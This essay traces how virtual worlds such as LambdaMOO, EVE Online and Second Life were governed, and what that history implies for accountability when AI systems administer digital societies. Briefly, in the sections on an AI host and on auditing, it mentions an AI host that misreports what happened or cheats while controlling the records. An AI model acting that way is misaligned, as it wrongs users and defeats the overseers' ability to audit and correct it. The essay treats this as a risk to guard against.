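# What the history of governing online virtual worlds teaches about AI systems administering digital societies

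## Who governs a virtual world, and what an AI administrator would take over

A virtual world is an online place that many people share at once, each acting through a character. It is persistent, meaning that it carries on when any one person logs off. Other characters keep moving about, and a house built on Monday is still there on Friday unless somebody has altered it. Two students, Roy Trubshaw and Richard Bartle, created the first virtual world in the late 1970s, a text-only program called MUD (Multi-User Dungeon). Later worlds had pictures and much larger populations. *The Laws of the Virtual Worlds* (Lastowka and Hunter, 2004) describes Blazing Falls, a town in the game The Sims Online, where more than 25,000 inhabitants held jobs, shared houses and went to nightclubs. The town had no courts and no visible police. People can take such places very seriously. In a survey the paper cites,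 a fifth of players of the fantasy game EverQuest said they lived mostly in the game's world.

The operator of a virtual world is the company or group that owns and runs its servers and code. The administrator is whoever uses the operator's powers day to day, whether paid staff, volunteers or an AI system. An AI administrator writes the world's rules, enforces them, or decides how the world responds to what people do. Players and operators have been fighting over these powers since the 1980s, in worlds including Habitat, LambdaMOO, EVE Online, Second Life, Old School RuneScape, League of Legends and Roblox. Those disputes provide good evidence of what can restrain an operator, but the same restraints may not work on an AI administrator.

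### What an operator can do

*Virtual Liberty* (Balkin, 2004) traces the operator's control to code and contract. Code determines what is possible in the world. The contract is the terms of service, which the operator writes and users must accept to enter. It covers conduct that code cannot easily prevent. Together, code and contract give the operator at least six powers.

Whoever runs a virtual world can change its code. In *Virtual Worldliness*, Bartle (2005) recalled adding a rabbit to MUD for a puzzle he had in mind. The program used unique names to distinguish objects and characters, so a player whose character was also named Rabbit could no longer play. Bartle offered him a new name, which he accepted, but Bartle would have added the rabbit even if the player had refused.

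The company that runs a virtual world can read its logs and watch players in real time without their knowledge. In March 2005, the support manager of World of Warcraft announced the permanent suspension of over a thousand accounts after an investigation into players who gathered the game's gold to sell for real money. The investigation presumably relied on the server's records, which the suspended players could not inspect.

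The operator of a virtual world can create money. The operator of There, a social world set on tropical islands, sold its currency at 1,787 Therebucks to the US dollar, a rate it reportedly picked arbitrarily, and consulted an economist on monetary policy. Worlds differ in permeability, meaning how easily money and goods pass between the world's economy and the outside economy. There's operator encouraged this trade, while Sony banned it in EverQuest, and the sellers moved to other auction sites.

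The operator of a virtual world can confiscate players' goods. A group of South Korean players stormed Giran castle and took it from another group, but the operator gave it back, saying that program errors had made the siege illegitimate. The group that had stormed the castle sued in June 2001, and the suit apparently ended without a ruling.

Banning is the power players encounter most often. In MUD it took the form of a command, Finger of Death, that disintegrated a character. Bartle added it after some players insisted that anything the code allowed must be legitimate, and he pointed out that by their logic the command was legitimate too. In a better-known case, Peter Ludlow ran a weblog, the *Alphaville Herald*, that reported on scams and alleged underage prostitution in a city of The Sims Online and criticized the game's owner, Electronic Arts, for tolerating them. The company terminated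 his account, and he lost his virtual house and two virtual cats. The company's stated reason was that his profile linked to the *Herald*, which linked to sites on how to cheat. Ludlow called this a pretext, a technicality that the company did not regularly enforce against anyone else.

Finally, the operator can shut the world down. When Uru's operator did so, about 300 players moved to another virtual world, There, and built a copy of their lost home.

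### Gods or governments

The state, the operator and the players each have some claim to govern a virtual world. *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (Bartle, 2006) ranks them in that order. The state can shut down a world that breaks its laws, because the hardware is in the real world. The operator rules inside the world as far as the state allows, and players organize themselves within whatever the operator's code permits. In a democracy, the players could in theory outvote the state, though Bartle knew of no case where this had happened. The legal scheme in *Digital sovereignty and jurisdictional complexities in the metaverse* (Balarabe, 2026) also includes states and user communities, but separates the companies that run platforms from the designers of the underlying protocols.

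Scholars have long disagreed about what to call the operator of a virtual world. Many described operators as governments, and bad ones, because they punish without trial, exile people and destroy property. Bartle agreed that operators do these things but denied that they are governments. A government can't change the laws of physics, so after it prohibits theft, it must catch thieves. An operator can prohibit theft in its terms of service, but it can also make theft impossible by rewriting the code so that no character can pick up another's belongings.

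Bartle concluded that players cannot depose an operator as people can depose a government, because nothing their characters do inside the world can take the code away from it. He also concluded that an operator, unlike a government, cannot give up its powers. Even if it promises to carry out whatever the players decide, it still has to choose each time whether to make the change, and everyone knows it could refuse. The game A Tale in the Desert let players pass laws while its developer openly kept a veto, an arrangement Bartle summed up as "A deity with a parliament is still a deity." By that reasoning, the operator also keeps its power under two later inventions, the player council and the binding poll. A player council is a body of players, usually elected, that advises the operator, and a binding poll is a player vote whose result the operator has promised to follow.

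He did consider a world whose players elect their gods, under a contract that serves as a constitution. It might work, he thought, but an elected faction could alter the physics to drive out its opponents long before anyone enforced the contract: "physics is instant, but the law takes time." This seems to me-

as it did to Bartle-a problem of speed more than of elections, and a sharper one if the administrator can rewrite code in seconds.

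Bartle also wanted operators to keep this power. Designers constantly rebalance a world, and almost any change that helps one group of players hurts another, so somebody must be free to overrule objections. His other reason was that he regarded designing a world as an art, which an outsider would destroy by dictating the world's physics. Both reasons fit a game but carry less weight in a place where people mainly work, trade and meet.

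Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, started from what the operator owes people, and compared The Sims Online to a company town. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that a company that owned a whole town could not use its property rights to stop people from handing out leaflets in the streets. Electronic Arts likewise controlled every street in Ludlow's city. Although nobody has to live in a virtual world, Balkin argued that people make friends and form attachments there, so they lose a lot if they have to leave in order to speak freely. He conceded that courts might reject the analogy, since American free-speech law restrains the state and not private companies, so he looked to legislatures instead. He wrote that the relationship between operators and players is often one "of governors to citizens" and calls for joint governance.

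He also expected the law to regulate virtual worlds more strictly as permeability rose. Once virtual goods have real prices, players will demand protection as consumers and owners. Operators may even lose the power to shut a world down, because a bankruptcy court might keep a failing one running to save the players' property. But he thought legislatures should leave some worlds alone, such as an imaginary "Gulag Online" in which harsh treatment is the point of the game.

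Lastowka and Hunter took a position between these two. They agreed with Bartle that operators' absolute control over the code frustrates attempts at democracy, a difficulty they called the "wizard problem". But they denied that operators can therefore do as they wish, and predicted that courts would refuse to enforce some one-sided terms of service. They still wanted inhabitants to work out their own law while real-world courts mostly stayed out. Balkin thought people had already invested too much time and money in virtual worlds for courts to stay out.

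Much of this dispute disappears once we separate an operator's power from its duties. Bartle was right about what an operator can do inside its world, and the lawyers hardly contest it. They were asking what the operator owes to players who are also citizens, and Bartle himself put the state above the operator. The remaining disagreement is over how far the state may dictate the code. Torabi (2026) has reopened this disagreement for immersive worlds whose designers build regulation into play, including AI-assisted enforcement, and asks who authorizes those designers. Torabi proposes freedom as non-domination as the criterion, the republican idea that a person is unfree while someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that other person never does.

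Unlike a god's subjects, players can leave for another world, or threaten to. Bartle called this power of exit "the only hard reason" for developers to listen. Friendships weaken it, because they can make people feel they have to stay in a world they no longer enjoy. Bartle had earlier admitted to underrating that pull.

In *The governance gap*, an opinion piece published in Internet Policy Review in September 2026, Christian Herman Engelbrecht of North-West University in South Africa argues that policy makers are neglecting this history. Publications on the "metaverse" jumped from 32 in 2021, the year Facebook renamed itself Meta, to 581 in 2022. Engelbrecht complains that the World Economic Forum and INTERPOL have since advanced governance frameworks that make little reference to decades of research on how virtual communities settled disputes. The complaint is fair, but Engelbrecht's version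 of the history is too optimistic. It credits governance mainly to the users, through reputation systems, community tribunals and informal settlement, and quotes Lastowka and Hunter's line that residents will "live and love and law for themselves". Lastowka and Hunter wrote that this would happen if the communities' efforts went well, and only after explaining at length why control by the wizards who run these worlds hinders this.

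### The three jobs

An AI administrator can hold any of three jobs, and they carry very different amounts of power.

Enforcing rules is an administrator's most common task. In 2005, Bartle explained why code alone could not do it. A character standing in a doorway may be protecting a wounded friend from a thief, or may be annoying someone who is trying to get in and help. Only the motive differs, so a person had to judge, at least until artificial intelligence improved. Operators have since handed much of this judging to machines, including in League of Legends and Roblox.

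AI systems write rules less often. Those rules include both the terms of service and the code, since code also determines what people may do. Drafting conduct rules looks easy to hand over, because companies' rules are already similar. *Homogenising harm across realities* (Ananny, 2026) found remarkably standardized definitions of harm across Horizon Worlds, VRChat, Roblox, Zepeto and Meta's social media standards. For code, the most striking example is Moltbook, a message board for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Moltbook is not a virtual world, but it has a large population. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents and over 4 million posts. Fortune (2026) reported that Schlicht and his own agent coded the site together, while Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* says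 he simply told the agent to create it, so it is unclear how many of the design decisions the agent made. The same agent reportedly makes announcements and deletes spam, though the source, SecureMolt's *Moltbook*, is an anonymous blog.

The third job is deciding how the world responds. Suppose a designer improves the physics so that axes can fell trees, and players discover that one magic axe also cuts through castle walls and into the treasury. In an ordinary world, fixed code determines whether the wall falls, and the designers decide whether it should have. Computer-run characters have long handled small parts of this work, such as setting what a merchant will pay for a sword. In some simulated towns, a language model now does far more of it as the host. The host is the party that runs the engine, which records actions and applies the rules. A host that misreports what happened can wrong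 people without breaking or changing any rule.

In Bartle's terms, an AI system that can only mute or ban people is an official, and the operator can overrule or dismiss it. One that can change the live code or determine what counts as having happened has a god's power over the inhabitants, even though the operator can still switch it off.

### Four tests

An accountability mechanism is an arrangement that makes the holder of power explain a decision, submit it to review, or put it right. Four questions separate the useful ones from the decorative:

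1. Can people learn what was done, and why?
2. Can someone other than the decider examine it?
3. Can a wrong be undone?
4. Has the mechanism ever bound the operator against its wishes?

Ludlow's ban shows that a player can know about a decision without being able to check or undo it. Electronic Arts gave him a reason, so he knew what had happened, but he could not establish whether it was the real one. To check that, an outsider would have needed to see how the company had treated other players with similar links, and it had no constitutional duty to show anyone. Operators can often restore what they take, as the return of Giran castle shows, but the choice to restore the castle or lift the ban lay with the operator.

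The fourth question is the hardest test to pass, because operators often give way when it suits them. A mechanism passes if it changed at least one decision against the operator's wishes and kept working afterwards. Second Life's players once staged a "tax revolt" and persuaded the company to modify its code. That was a real concession, but players have to organize each protest from scratch, and protesting gives them no standing right to an answer.

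## How LambdaMOO's programmers gave players power and took it back

LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual world where players could talk and program new rooms, objects and commands. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, started it in October 1990 and announced it publicly in February 1991, according to *LambdaMOO*, an essay in the series 50 Years of Text Games. In 1993 its programmers promised to build whatever the players voted for. They withdrew the promise in 1996, arguing that nobody can maintain a society's code without making social decisions. If they were right, an AI administrator can't run a world purely as a technician either.

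### Leaving the nest

Curtis and a few early players, called wizards, had full control of the program. In *Virtual(ly) Law*, the fullest study of how LambdaMOO made its laws, Mnookin (1996) described them as benevolent dictators. The wizards set the rules of conduct, settled disputes and decided how much disk space each player could use for building. They could punish the worst offenders with a command that deleted a character and its account. Players called this "toading" because the command in older games turned the offender into a toad.

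By late 1992 more than 800 people a week were connecting from almost 30 countries, and the wizards were losing the struggle to keep order. On December 9 Curtis posted a memo titled "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction". "This society has left the nest," he wrote. The wizards would give up discipline and arbitration and act only as systems programmers, keeping the software running and stopping anyone else from acquiring wizard powers. He handed the rest to the players at large, who had no procedure for deciding anything. (Mnookin dates the memo to early 1993, but the wizards gave the December date themselves in a later announcement, which Stivale (1997), in *help manners*, reprinted in full.)

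The gap showed within four months, when a player called Mr. Bungle attacked other characters in LambdaMOO's crowded living room on a Monday night in March 1993. He used a "voodoo doll", a program that made characters appear to do things their players had never typed, to show several of them in violent sexual acts. Other players threw him out of the room, but the doll worked at a distance, and he carried on until a veteran player caged his character. Julian Dibbell, a journalist who had recently joined LambdaMOO, told the story in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). One of the women whose characters Mr. Bungle had used told Dibbell that she was in tears as she wrote her public complaint.

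She asked for Mr. Bungle to be toaded. As many as 50 players backed her and perhaps a dozen objected, but only a wizard could issue the command, and the wizards had said they would no longer make such decisions. On the third day, about 30 players met to decide what to do. Some argued that he had broken no rule because there were none, and others wanted the wizards back in charge. A third group wanted players to handle such cases with a command that hides an offender's text from whoever uses it. That would have hidden the assault from its victims but not from everyone else in the room. The meeting ended without a decision. A wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little all evening, then deleted Mr. Bungle on his own.

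Dibbell gave two different accounts of that decision. In The Village Voice he wrote that JoeFeedback acted alone. At the MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994), he said the wizard had concluded that there was a consensus. Both could be true. LambdaMOO had about 1,500 regular participants at the time, but no more than 30 had come to the meeting and nobody had counted votes, so JoeFeedback had to judge for himself what the community wanted.

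Curtis returned from a business trip, spent most of a day reading the arguments, and announced a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. A few anarchists grumbled that he was imposing democracy by decree. Meanwhile, Mr. Bungle's player had opened a new internet account and returned as "Dr. Jest". According to Stivale, the players' own arbitration system eventually expelled Dr. Jest, who refused to recognize its authority.

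### From petition to law

Mnookin set out the procedure as it stood in early 1996:

1. A player whose character is at least 30 days old writes a petition for a change that needs a programmer to carry it out. A public mailing list opens for debate.
2. Once ten players have signed, the author can submit the petition to the wizards.
3. A wizard "vets" it against five criteria. The subject must be one that petitions may cover, the text must be precise enough to implement, the change must be technically feasible, it must not endanger the working of the program, and it must be unlikely to conflict with real-world law. Wizards may not refuse a petition because they think it a bad idea. They also write notes on how they would implement it, so that voters can see roughly what they would get.
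4. The author gathers further signatures, up to 5 percent of the average number of votes on past ballots. If too few players sign in time, the petition lapses.
5. Players vote for two weeks, and can change their votes until the end. The wizards implement the proposal if the votes in favor outnumber those against by two to one.

If past ballots had drawn an average of 1,000 votes, close to the turnout on several ballots of the period, a petition would have needed ten signatures to reach a wizard and 50 to reach the voters. To pass, it then needed at least twice as many votes in favor as against. In 1994, after the Bungle affair, players voted on a measure recommending permanent expulsion for "virtual rape". It received 541 votes in favor and 379 against, with 167 abstentions. That was 217 short of the 758 it needed, even though 59 percent of those who took a side supported it.

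The system did produce laws, and by February 1, 1996, players had approved 44 ballots. One gave experienced players a command to eject a misbehaving guest for an hour, and another let players bar people they disliked from their own rooms. A third prohibited petition authors from bribing people to sign.

But the wizards still had discretion at two points, before the vote and after it. Vetting gave them more of it than the five criteria suggest. One petition would have let players settle disputes with a game of Scrabble. A wizard refused it because two friends could stage a dispute and agree that the winner should receive extra disk space. The objection was sensible, but it was a prediction about how people would behave and had little to do with whether the code would run. A more ambitious petition, for a bill of rights, failed to pass vetting for over a year because the wizards found its details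 too unclear to implement. After a vote, somebody had to turn a paragraph of English into a program, which, as Mnookin pointed out, necessarily involves interpreting it.

In spring 1995 a group of players proposed an elected Judicial Review Board to check the wizards' power over petitions. The board would have heard challenges to a wizard's decision to vet a petition and to the way a wizard had implemented one. A player could have brought a case by showing a direct interest in it or by collecting fifteen signatures. More people voted for the board than against it, but not the two-to-one majority it needed, so nobody outside the wizards' ranks ever got formal power to review what they did.

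### Arbitration and its secrets

Players also voted to create a kind of court system. Anyone who had belonged to LambdaMOO for four months could volunteer as an arbitrator. An injured player could bring a dispute against one other player, and the two agreed on an arbitrator or took one at random. Anybody could comment on the case's public mailing list. The other arbitrators then voted on the arbitrator's decision, and overturned it if at least five opposed it and they outnumbered its supporters.

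An arbitrator could cut a player's disk space, destroy objects, remove powers, order community service, or ban the player temporarily or permanently. Officially, even the wizards were subject to arbitration, though many players doubted it, and only a wizard could carry out most of the punishments. Arbitrators could not make general rules, and their decisions set no precedent, so players had to argue again in each case about what counted as harassment.

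Public comment changed outcomes. One arbitrator heard a complaint against lucifuge2, a character who kept insulting players and moving them against their will to places such as "Hell". The arbitrator first proposed to reveal where lucifuge2 was connecting from. After objections on the mailing list, the penalty became two months in a restricted status. The status's inventor had modeled it on the "time out" at a four-year-old's day care.

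The SamIAm case of 1994 went much worse. SamIAm had been the first to second the call for Mr. Bungle's deletion. Other players accused him of abusing and threatening people, and a character called Gru brought the case. According to Stivale, who admitted that he was SamIAm's friend and not a neutral witness, Gru was standing in for accusers whose names the arbitrator kept secret, and the arbitrator never published the charges. One accuser also wrote to the administrator of the computer system at SamIAm's workplace, who made him give up LambdaMOO altogether. SamIAm therefore could not defend himself, and the arbitrator suspended him for six months. A LambdaMOO wizard later denied that there had been any secret procedure and said that Gru had brought the case on his own initiative.

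It is as hard to judge between them now as it was for players then. The arbitrator may have had a good reason for secrecy, since people who complain of threats can be in danger if they are named. But LambdaMOO's safeguards depended on everyone being able to read the case. When an arbitrator closed the record, players could not comment on the evidence, and there was no confidential reviewer to examine it instead.

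SamIAm's suspension ended in January 1995, and a new character named Tchinek appeared at about the same time, claiming to represent a group. Tchinek published the letter to SamIAm's workplace. When the letter's writer brought disputes over this, Tchinek filed a dispute against every arbitrator in LambdaMOO and then withdrew it. The software would not assign a case to an arbitrator who had been in a dispute with one of the parties, so nobody could try Tchinek. The wizards patched the program immediately. The arbitrators who eventually heard the cases declined to punish Tchinek and said the system needed fixing instead. In April 1995 the players passed a ballot to close the loopholes.

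### Why the wizards came back

On May 16, 1996, the wizards posted "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction". Class notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare wrongly date this reversal to 1998. The copy that Stivale reprinted has a 1996 timestamp precise to the second, Mnookin gives the same day, and the notes themselves list 1993 to 1996 as the more democratic years.

The wizards kept petitions and arbitration but reserved the right to veto any arbitrator's decision and to reinterpret or veto any clause of a ballot that had passed. They might also refuse to vet petitions for reasons outside the five criteria. They explained that the line between "technical" and "social" decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be". They said they had been making social decisions all along and would now do so openly.

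The factual part of this is true. The Scrabble refusal was a social decision labeled technical. So was the patch after Tchinek's maneuver, since it determined whether a particular person could be put on trial. In another case, a player created and destroyed hundreds of objects to get the one numbered 93939. A wizard named Nosredna could have treated this as misuse of the database and stopped it, but took the player to arbitration, as an ordinary player would. Much of the discussion that followed was about where a wizard's technical authority ended. The players couldn't separate technical matters from social ones either. They once considered allowing ballots on "purely social" matters that needed no programming, and Mnookin noted that even this would have required a wizard to edit the help text.

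The difficulty of separating technical decisions from social ones doesn't fully explain the reversal, though. They were just as hard to separate in December 1992, so this can't explain why the wizards waited until May 1996. The wizards' conclusion doesn't follow from that difficulty either. If any technical decision may have social effects, one could equally infer that more of the wizards' decisions needed outside review, which is roughly what supporters of the Judicial Review Board had wanted a year earlier. The wizards instead announced that "we will no longer attempt to justify every action we take".

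Harassment explains the timing better. The wizards wrote that the abuse they received whenever they failed to stay out of social affairs was "more than we are now willing to bear", and that in three and a half years nobody had found a way to stop disruptive players from making their work intolerable. Stivale's chronology fits this. The fights over arbitration ran through 1995, and at the end of that year Tchinek brought a formal dispute over Curtis's right to have created the ballot system. I don't think harassment is a rival explanation, because the wizards had made a promise they could not keep. They had promised to make no social decisions, and every patch they made gave somebody grounds to accuse them of breaking that promise.

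Low participation is a weaker candidate, because the wizards did not give turnout as a reason and low turnout does not make a vote harder to implement. On most ballots, only about 20 percent of the eligible players who logged in during the voting period voted, and politics fell to those with the most time and stamina. Amy Bruckman, who ran another text world at MIT, illustrated the problem in a talk recorded in MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996) by reading out a message picked at random from the last 1,000 on LambdaMOO's social-issues list. In it, a player defended having called another player a "fascist bitch", which Bruckman described as relatively tame. One message is a small sample, but *50 Years of Text Games* also reported that many core members stopped logging in as the politics turned vicious.

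Unclear ballots contributed to the deadlock. Stivale blamed the failure of most 1995 reforms partly on political indifference and partly on uncertainty about how they would restrict people's freedom. He voted against the anti-rape measure because he thought it failed to separate abuse from play. Mnookin disagreed about the underlying problem. She wrote that the proposals were very detailed because the wizards would not otherwise have vetted them. The players were divided over whether LambdaMOO should have law at all. One faction wanted a constitution and a supreme court. Another proposed letting players hit each other with virtual plastic bats and banishing for a day any offender who took enough blows. That proposal lost narrowly, by 345 votes to 376. Ballots needed a two-to-one majority to pass, so neither side could overrule the other.

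That deadlock helps explain why the players put up with the wizards' return. The day after the wizards announced it, a player proposed a ballot measure giving the population's consent, which passed by 321 votes to 111. Another 272 voters abstained, so fewer than half of those who took part voted yes. Some players had mocked the ballot, and one compared it to consenting to the sunrise. Mnookin thought many voters saw no point in opposing the inevitable, while others were relieved that the quarreling might stop.

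The wizards had also said they would shut LambdaMOO down eight weeks after a simple majority voted to close it. Players forced such a vote in March 1997 and rejected closure by 1,406 to 95, with the highest turnout in LambdaMOO's history. The turnout shows that people would vote when they cared about the result. The vote is weak evidence of whether they liked being ruled by wizards, because the only alternative was to close LambdaMOO.

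LambdaMOO's ballots did not meet the test that a mechanism must change a decision against the operator's wishes and then keep working. Neither Mnookin nor Stivale reports a ballot that the wizards opposed and carried out anyway, and after 1996 the wizards could veto whatever they liked. The players had little to bargain with because they paid nothing, unlike the subscribers whose votes Old School RuneScape's owner later promised to follow. A year after the reversal, the players had built no major new institutions, although disputes had become less frequent. Some players had noticed that it was now easier to find a sympathetic wizard and ask for help.

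### Who owns the machine

Bruckman reported a failure of her own in her MIT talk, less than four weeks before the LambdaMOO wizards' announcement. Her world, MediaMOO, was a meeting place for about 1,000 media researchers, who used their real names. She thought LambdaMOO's direct democracy had failed and wanted to try representatives instead. MediaMOO had an elected council from November 1993, and because the vote count updated every hour, voters could in principle remove a councilor within the hour.

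The council lasted less than a year. Bruckman had let it choose its own way of making decisions, and one member insisted on consensus, which the council could then abandon only by consensus. One of its first problems was an accusation of sexual harassment made by one of its own members. Councilors with jobs could not keep up with opponents who had all day to write. Bruckman never fully gave up control, and even her tentative opinions carried extra weight because she was the founder. When the council excluded SamIAm because of the charges at LambdaMOO, she accepted the decision at first, but reversed it after a public discussion raised doubts about the evidence. The reversal may well have been fair, but it also showed that she was still in charge. She concluded that an online community can't really be democratic unless its members own the machine it runs on.

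The Confederation of Democratic Simulators has come closer to that than most. It has governed itself since September 2004 inside Second Life, which the company Linden Lab owns. Its own history, *Democracy in the Metaverse*, compares it to an apartment owners' association. The elected government holds the land, and anyone who takes a parcel and pays the monthly fees becomes a citizen with a vote. A Scientific Council, whose members nominate themselves based on their knowledge of the constitution, can block unconstitutional laws. The elected assembly can impeach council members without giving a reason.

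In 2006 the citizens broke with one of the founders, whom the group accuses of misinformation and legal threats, and renamed their city. That October they set up a professional judiciary with a code of procedure more than 100 pages long. Within a few months they repealed it as unworkable and gave the judicial powers back to the Scientific Council. Unlike LambdaMOO's players, they had enough votes to undo a failed legal experiment.

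The Confederation has lasted a remarkable twenty years, although that account comes from the group itself, which is small enough to call itself a niche experiment. I suspect it has lasted largely because it attempts less. Like a landlord, its government can reclaim land and ban people, but it does not touch Second Life's code. Members have money in the land and a shared interest in its upkeep, and those who dislike the government can sell and move elsewhere in Second Life. Linden Lab, which owns Second Life, does not recognize virtual governments, and the Confederation has never had to find out what would happen if it voted against the company.

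### An AI that only carries out the rules

LambdaMOO is good evidence against taking at face value a claim that an AI system in charge of a virtual world only carries out rules the people choose. A company that puts such a system in charge might well make that claim, much as Curtis did about the wizards in 1992.

The anti-rape measure, which did not pass, exempted "speech" and penalized "acts", but speech could still count as an offense if it referred "explicitly and provokingly" to a character performing a rape. An AI administrator enforcing that text would have to decide, perhaps thousands of times a day, which messages were provoking enough. It would therefore decide the meaning of a rule the players had chosen. Better drafting could reduce the number of hard cases, but the measure's author had already tried to draft carefully.

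The same goes for the earlier stages. If an AI system turns players' proposals into code, it also judges whether they are clear and feasible, and a proposal it judges unclear may never reach a vote. The bill of rights stalled at that stage for more than a year without any wizard having to say he opposed it.

Abuse would not wear down an AI system as it did the wizards, so the system might keep a promise of restraint for longer. But in 1996 the wizards ruled out a similar idea in advance, a "wizard machine" that would run wizard-level code "with NO human intervention at all". They pointed out that LambdaMOO ran on one computer at one site under real-world law, and that somebody would be responsible for what happened on it. However capable an AI administrator is, the people responsible for it will still receive the complaints and legal letters, and they can take back control as the wizards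 did.

Some of LambdaMOO's procedures would be worth copying. The implementation notes let voters see before a ballot what the programmers intended to build, and an AI administrator could go further by showing how a proposed rule would have decided last month's cases. The Judicial Review Board would have given people other than the wizards the power to rule that a wizard had misread a ballot, but LambdaMOO never got one. Officially, the wizards were neutral technicians who made no social decisions, so there was nothing to appeal. That fiction made the lack of a board easier to accept.

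## How EVE Online policed its own staff and let players elect a council

The company that ran EVE Online gave players an elected council they hadn't asked for, after it had kept quiet about an employee who cheated. LambdaMOO's players had voted on a board to review the wizards but never got one.

EVE is a space game that the Icelandic company CCP Games released in May 2003. All its players share one universe. They form corporations, which join into alliances that can have thousands of members and fight each other for territory. CCP does not punish players for robbing or betraying one another inside the game. Players tolerate this from their rivals, but the arrangement only works if the company's own staff don't take sides.

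### A developer's blueprints

CCP's employees use names starting with "CCP" when they write to players. One of them, CCP t20, also played the game incognito, which the company allowed. His character belonged to Reikoku, a corporation in Band of Brothers, one of the most powerful alliances. In June 2006 he obtained several blueprints he had no right to. A blueprint lets its owner manufacture ships or ammunition, and the best are worth a fortune in the game's currency. t20 listed six in his confession, *On Recent Allegations* (2007). The Escapist, an online games magazine, counted ten and reported that he had passed them to Reikoku.

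CCP found out that same summer, during a routine audit of developers' accounts, but didn't tell the players. Its chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, writing as CCP Hellmar, admitted in *The Commitment* (2007) that the company usually dismissed staff for such things but had been more lenient this time. *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* (Ireland, 2013), an anthropologist's study of EVE's politics, reports that the blueprints stayed in the game for eight months. Some players believed that the profits had helped to pay for a war that destroyed a rival alliance, Ascendant Frontier, but they couldn't check this because the records were on CCP's servers.

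The story came out through a player called Kugutsumen, whose hobby was getting into other groups' private forums, by bribery among other methods, and selling what he found for in-game currency. In Reikoku's messages he found signs that some of its members were CCP employees, and he identified the developer behind one of the characters. The Escapist reported that he offered to help CCP investigate, and that the company banned five of his accounts, citing, among other rules, a ban on publicizing subscribers' personal information. He then published his findings. CCP's moderators set their forum to delete posts containing certain keywords, and the community manager told Kugutsumen that they had nothing to discuss until he took his material down.

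In its first public statement on the affair, CCP acknowledged that an employee's identity had become known within his corporation seven months earlier, and said it had investigated and taken action "where appropriate". It did not mention blueprints, and it expressed confidence that its procedures would prevent misconduct or quickly reveal it. Players kept pressing the company, and on February 9, 2007 t20 confessed and Pétursson admitted the leniency. CCP took the blueprints back to raffle them off, but as of that day it had still not dismissed t20.

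The audit had therefore detected the problem, but its weakness was that it reported to managers who could withhold the result, and they did. After Kugutsumen's leak, they no longer could. Within days the company had to explain itself and undo what it could, though it had known the essential facts for months.

Leaks are a crude way to hold people to account, however. CCP removed the characters of several developers it had cleared, only because Kugutsumen had exposed them. Other accusations at the time, including one that a volunteer had tipped off an alliance about an event, remained hearsay in The Escapist's account. Kugutsumen was not a neutral investigator either, since he sold intelligence to the enemies of the people he spied on. He also lost five accounts for it, which would discourage most people from exposing something similar.

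### Internal affairs

Pétursson wrote that CCP had been building an internal affairs unit since early January 2007, a month before the scandal broke. If so, the leak didn't prompt CCP to create the unit, though it gave the company a good reason to publicize it. In *CCP's Director of Internal Affairs* (2007), a former customer-support official writing as CCP Arkanon introduced himself as the unit's head. He could read all the game's logs, query its database, interview staff and shut down their accounts. A programmer would build him more detailed logs as needed. He had taken part in the 2006 investigation, and he thought the only problem was what happened after the discovery.

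CCP made dismissal the fixed penalty for any employee it found guilty of such misconduct. This was a sensible response to the failure of 2006, when managers had used their discretion to go easy on a colleague. But the company still decided who was guilty and what to tell the players. Arkanon answered to CCP's chief operating officer, and a committee of CCP insiders checked his decisions.

The unit's first public test came in May 2007, when one of the largest player groups posted thousands of accusations on CCP's forums over a holiday weekend and spread them to other websites. Arkanon counted four separate allegations in *Update on investigation into allegations of misconduct* (2007). Two days later, he declared three of them false in *IA investigation update* (2007), but he gave much better evidence against one than against the other two.

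The first was that a developer, CCP Sharkbait, had joined a player corporation to spy on its alliance. Arkanon published a May 6 request for help with the corporation's factories and the internal emails passing the problem to Sharkbait, who joined the corporation, fixed it and left. This evidence is fairly convincing. The corporation claimed to know nothing of the request, but whoever sent it could confirm or deny the story. CCP also promised to notify corporations before its developers joined them again.

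The second allegation was that staff had rigged a story event. The accusers had a leaked planning document that gave CCP the option to "stack the cards" for one side. Arkanon mostly repeated an earlier statement by the community manager, who had called the document a draft and said nothing new justified reopening the matter. CCP had canceled the event after the leak, so there was no outcome to examine.

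The third allegation concerned a volunteer who said CCP had dismissed him unfairly. Arkanon showed one complaint against him and referred to internal discussions that outsiders couldn't read. The fourth, against another developer, was missing from the report, although Arkanon said other investigations would continue.

He then called the accusers' campaign a "social engineering effort" meant to undermine EVE and wrote that the company's lawyers would look into it. He may have been right about their motives, given the campaign's timing. But it is odd for an investigator to deliver his verdicts and the company's counterattack in the same signed document. This shows why a unit like his can't settle a dispute about the company's honesty, even when its findings are correct.

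Players had good reason to trust Arkanon's unit to catch employees who cheated for their own benefit, because CCP wanted to catch them too, but much less reason to trust it when the truth would embarrass CCP. Arkanon mentioned that his work had sometimes led to the dismissal of staff and volunteers, but he gave no names or numbers. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy could have checked such claims without exposing anyone. Any auditor also needs accurate logs. t20 could take blueprints but does not seem to have altered the records, whereas a host that cheats, like the one in a later experiment with AI agents, may also control the records.

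### A voice but not a vote

CCP had already tried consulting players in 2003, when it picked representatives itself and let them talk to developers by text chat for six weeks at a time. It gave up because the meetings were slow and covered little. After the blueprint scandal, Pétursson revived the idea, this time with elections. He told a reporter that a government accused of corruption cannot just keep denying it and has to create "transparency and robust institutions and oversight". He wanted the Council of Stellar Management to provide some of that oversight.

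Pétur Óskarsson, who designed the council, had studied LambdaMOO. He thought its players had lacked a way to reach agreement before their proposals got to the programmers. In his scheme, players would debate proposals on a forum, the council would vote on which to forward, and CCP would decide. When CCP announced the council in November 2007, it invited Richard Bartle to speak. He told the developers that the players would have power "just so long as they do exactly what you want".

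Nearly 25,000 accounts took part in the first election, in May 2008, according to the council's former white paper, in which CCP Games set out the council's rules and history. CCP explained that voters in most democracies can replace the people who make the laws, but that "this model cannot be emulated" in EVE because the game relies on CCP's technical support. The company instead offered representatives a chance to discuss the game's development as its employees do, without a vote on what CCP built.

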